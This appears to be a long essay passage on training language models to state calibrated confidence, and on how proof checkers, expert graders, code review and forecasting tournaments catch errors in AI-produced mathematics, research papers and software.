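The average over the six unfamiliar datasets obscures large calibration errors in both directions. On CommonsenseQA, a set of easy everyday questions, the RLCR model was right 91% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.30. It must have been very underconfident, since a model that is right so often has little room for overconfidence. The untrained model's calibration error there was 0.00, so training made calibration worse. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence.

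If the model was consistently overconfident or consistently underconfident within each dataset, its average confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA. That is a difference of 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79 points. The model seems to have learned a level of caution that suited its training questions, then adjusted it in the right direction but by much too little. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants may have had a similar problem.

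One SimpleQA question asked who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018. The untrained model gave a wrong name with 95% confidence, and the RLVR model gave a different wrong name with 100%. The RLCR model was also wrong, but its output described the person it named as not well known in the field and gave a confidence of 25%. That low confidence would help a user decide to look the answer up, but only if they had somewhere to look.

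The trained model's confidence could also be inconsistent across answers. Damani and colleagues asked it the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers, only one of which could be right. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%, as they should be. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though less so than after RLVR.

### Later versions and their disagreements

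Researchers who followed up this work in 2026 disagree about whether the squared-gap reward transfers to new subjects and whether it costs accuracy.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, doubt that calibration transfers from one subject to another. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on trivia and other factual questions and tested it on school mathematics. With a squared-gap reward, its calibration error fell from 42.0% to 15.7% on the factual questions but rose slightly on the mathematics, from 32.2% to 33.3%. With their own method, the error was 7.2% on the factual questions and 3.2% on the mathematics.

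This conflicts less with Damani and colleagues' results than it seems to. Jenane and colleagues trained only the confidence and left the answers fixed, so they did not test RLCR in full. On the same school mathematics problems, training on HotpotQA reduced the calibration error of Damani and colleagues' model only from 0.22 to 0.20. Both experiments suggest that training a model to match its confidence to its accuracy on factual questions helps little with arithmetic.

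Jenane and colleagues' method replaces the outcome with a smoother target. They ask the untrained model each question many times, measure how much the meaning of its answers varies, and use a set of answers already marked right or wrong to convert that variation into a probability of error. They then reward the model for predicting this probability, which is far more informative than a single right or wrong. The method evidently worked on the mathematics, but it largely misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows no variation and the training rewards it for being confident.

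Lee and Lee (2026) report in *RL-ARC* that RLCR lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss when they trained on mathematics (72.7% with RLCR, 72.9% with RLVR). In Lee and Lee's tests on six sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% after RLCR and 56.9% after RLVR. Two of the sets have only 30 problems each, so solving about four more of those problems would close the gap. The gap was much larger for a Llama model, which scored 52.1% after RLCR and 59.5% after RLVR. The proof that the reward favors both honesty and accuracy applies to a model that has found the best possible strategy, and training can stop short of it.

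Lee and Lee address this by asking the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. A right answer loses points if the two ratings differ, and a wrong answer loses extra points if the model was confident in its reasoning. Accuracy recovered to 56.5% and 56.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on unfamiliar subjects fell to 0.16, compared with 0.20 under RLCR and 0.50 under RLVR.

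Part of that improvement may come from a reward that is no longer quite proper. If both new penalties have weight λ and the model chooses its second number to lose as little as possible, it does best to state a confidence of

p ÷ [1 + λp(1 − p)]

which is always less than p unless the answer is certain. With λ = 1, a model that has a 50% chance of being right should say 40%. This rewards understatement, and in a model that is overconfident on new subjects, a push toward understatement will bring the measured error down whether or not the model knows itself any better.

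Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. Where only one answer can be right, the reward also requires the confidences to total no more than 100%. This suits questions where the evidence leaves several possibilities open. In a test of medical diagnosis, the model's lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with RLCR. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the other model. A doctor who intends to order further tests might therefore prefer the list, but the single answer is better for a patient who will act on the first suggestion. In programming, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

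### Training without an answer key for every question

All of these methods need questions with known answers, so the external check comes during learning, as it does for a fire commander. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, try to reduce how many known answers the training needs. They use 1,024 labelled answers to calibrate a judge, a model that estimates the probability that another model's answer is right. The judge then supplies the rewards for thousands of problems without access to the answer key.

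A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a standard mathematics test, about as much as a model trained with the answer key (76.9%). Training with random rewards raised the score by only 0.65 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The judge had 26 billion parameters and was much more capable than the model it graded. Agnihotri and Kapoor also work for the company that built the judge.

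The judge did worse on problems that the small model mostly failed before training, giving answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when the true figure was 0.17. This matters because people would most want such a judge for questions that nobody can mark, and many of those are hard. The researchers found the overconfidence only because they had kept the answer key.

There is little published evidence on whether the largest commercial models receive this kind of training. The models trained in these experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Agnihotri and Kapoor examined the use of judges to supply rewards for several leading Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4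 and Kimi K3, and found that none of the developers reported whether the judges' scores were calibrated. The report on an earlier Kimi model listed better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

Good calibration can also be of little use to the user, since a model can achieve it by stating its average success rate as its confidence in every answer. Lee and Lee's results on unfamiliar subjects come close to this. Training with their method reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error on those subjects from 0.49 to 0.16, but a right answer still had only a 54% chance of receiving a higher confidence than a wrong one. A user could tell from these confidences that the model is often wrong, but could hardly tell which answers were wrong.

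Nobody knows how often people or models answer questions about free will correctly, even on average. A person or model trained on trivia, forecasts and mathematics could still state a confidence, and it might well be lower and more sensible than before training. But the figure would depend on the assumption that arguments about free will go wrong about as often as answers to training questions that felt equally hard. The nearest available test would use disputes that took a long time to settle. Researchers could train a model only on text written before a dispute was settled, ask how confident it is in each side, and compare its answers with what people later found out.

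## AI reasoning in use, with and without outside verification

People now use similar AI models to write mathematical proofs, research papers and software. A program can check every step of some of the proofs, while only specialists can judge the papers. Some of the software goes into use without any person reading it. Because the tasks differ as well as the checks, these cases can't isolate the effect of checking, but they do show which errors each kind of check catches in practice.

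### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a proof assistant, the kind of tool Voevodsky adopted. The author writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and Lean's core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. An author who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in place of its proof, so readers look for any that remain. Quartz (2026) reported that ten proofs released by OpenAI in August contained no "sorry".

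Lean doesn't check whether a theorem matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. Any statement about every even prime number greater than 2 is also provable, because there are no such numbers. Someone who accidentally writes an impossible condition into a theorem can therefore get a valid proof of a theorem that applies to nothing.

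People still have to read the formal statement and its definitions, but these are usually much shorter than the proof. They also have to decide whether the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. Checking the proofs in Lean would not have exposed this mistake, because Lean doesn't check whether a result is new.

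### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, with a version in Lean (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours putting it into Lean. The article also reported that nobody had yet verified the proof independently, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted it.

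Much of the later argument was about credit. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still called the solution controversial, but it described no accusation of an error in the proof.

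On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's repository. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative said about half of the results lacked full verification. The two figures may count different things. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

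OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the company also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems, while Infobae's November report credits outside experts. That report also cites an article in The Conversation, which says flaws in some of the corrected manuscripts had invalidated their conclusions.

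The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only problems found within a day, so the true error rate could be much higher. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had been formally verified. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable but some to contain serious errors. An independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

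Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The failures matter because every failed attempt is also a chance to produce a convincing false proof. Suppose a model truly solves 300 problems and produces a convincing false proof for 2% of the problems it can't solve:

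| | 600 problems tried | 4,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| True solutions | 300 | 300 |
| Convincing false proofs | 6 | 74 |
| Share of claimed solutions that are false | 2% | 20% |

A reader who sees only the claimed solutions can't tell which column applies. If Lean has accepted every proof, the reader can learn a lot about the model's ability from the number of failures, but nothing about whether the published proofs are valid. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had not reported the number of failures for its ten August results either (Willison (2026)). That omission matters less for judging whether the results are correct, because all ten had Lean proofs.

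### Proofs that experts had to grade

Other projects asked mathematicians to grade every answer. In February 2026, mathematicians set ten research-level problems, called First Proof, to test whether AI could produce correct proofs in specialised fields. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* credits OpenAI's internal model with five correct solutions and publicly available models with two. OpenAI's model had some help, since experts reviewed its output and the company asked it to expand on some answers.

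In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 of Erdős's problems that were listed as open, and used AI to filter out the answers that looked wrong. Experts then graded 200 of the remaining answers. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

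More than two thirds of the answers that passed the AI filter were wrong. Lean would have rejected the flawed proofs, but it could have accepted the other 50 correct answers, which misread the question, if the formal statement had repeated the misreading. The leading models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages probably don't apply to OpenAI's October manuscripts.

### Research papers graded by the original authors

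No program can certify that a research paper answers its question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. One of the researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

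The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. They did the engineering alone, except for one bug that people had to fix in the software that ran them. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

One paper was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other paper was about the personalities that language models adopt. Its grader objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied, and that one of its measures might be circular.

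An automatic test would have missed these errors. It could have confirmed that the code ran, that the agents' scripts reproduced the reported results, and that both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. But it takes judgement to see that a few failed signals can't rule out all the others, or that convenient examples make a result look more general than it is.

Each agent could send its paper to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a new approach. The reviews listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents seem to have given all of them similar weight. So, unlike models that fail to notice their own mistakes, these agents went wrong despite receiving the relevant criticism. The reviewer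 may not have been very discerning, though, since both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

Greater reasoning effort did help. In trial runs with reasoning switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers, though the basic failures were the same. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also produced a poor paper.

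Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Ordinary anonymous review would not have been a reliable alternative. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

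### Software that fewer people read

Software has automatic tests, and a serious fault may appear once people use the program. Programmers also usually review one another's changes, submitted as pull requests, before merging them into the main code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

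| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

AI accounted for only part of the extra output. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

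The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew faster than their share of the total, because the company's total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

If this had let many more faults through, one might expect developers to revert (undo) more merged changes, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because users and automatic tests can find a serious fault even if no reviewer read the code, and such faults often lead to a revert.

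A flat revert rate can't show that quality stayed the same, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change. The rate is roughly

share of changes with a serious fault × chance that somebody notices and reverts it

The revert rate is 2% whether 4% of changes are faulty and developers revert half of those, or 8% are faulty and they revert a quarter. Developers who read less of the code might well notice fewer faults. Reverts also miss problems that appear later, such as code that works today but is hard to change next year. Developers may also have given AI the safer tasks, in which case a low revert rate for AI-written changes is weak evidence of how AI would do on riskier tasks.

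The merge rate is weaker evidence of quality because a change can merge more easily when fewer people examine it. The rate may also reflect a project's rules or how busy its reviewers are.

This company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new code repositories, so other companies may see different results. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared 332 active repositories and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8 percentage points. But the gap was not consistent when weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it.

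*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that changes written by bots and reviewed by GitHub's Copilot had a 21.5% lower merge rate. The changes may have been worse, or they may have suited the projects less well.

### Forecasts scored by events

Forecasting tournaments provide an outside check that neither the forecaster nor its developer controls, because the organisers choose the questions and events determine the answers. Unlike a collection of selected proofs, a tournament's results include an entrant's bad forecasts as well as its good ones. In 2026, an AI system for the first time won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus.

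Winning still takes some luck. Suppose 50 unrelated events each have a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster gives all of them 70%, and an overconfident rival gives all of them 80%. The rival gets the better Brier score if at least 38 of the events happen, which has about a 22% chance. With 200 events, the rival's chance of scoring better falls to about 5%. A single win is therefore weaker evidence of good calibration than a long record, particularly if a developer enters several systems and publicises only the best.

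The questions also have to resolve soon, as in the Good Judgment Project, so even a long record of wins would be weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts twenty years ahead.

### Errors that nobody records

Most of these records reflect the choices of whoever kept them. OpenAI ran its model on the mathematical problems, decided which results to publish and issued the corrections. The software company gave He and colleagues its data and took no part in the analysis or writing, but the data are confidential, so outsiders can't examine them. Companies have good reasons to publicise successes, so public examples of AI reasoning are probably better than typical ones. Critics may favour failures, since a withdrawn proof attracts more attention than one that stands.

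Even an honest record leaves out errors that nobody has found. Two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many there are. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same set of manuscripts. One finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, including 4 that the first reviewer also found. The estimated total is

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

The second reviewer found a third of the errors that the first had found, so the 10 errors she found are probably about a third of the total. Together they found 18 different errors, which suggests that about 12 remain.

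The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors. If they had 8 errors in common instead of 4, the estimated total would be only 15, and the 14 they found would seem to be nearly all of them. Using two copies of one AI model as the reviewers would be especially likely to make the estimate too low, because an error that neither can recognise never enters the calculation. A company could instead ask people and different AI models to review a random sample of its unread code, and compare what each group finds.
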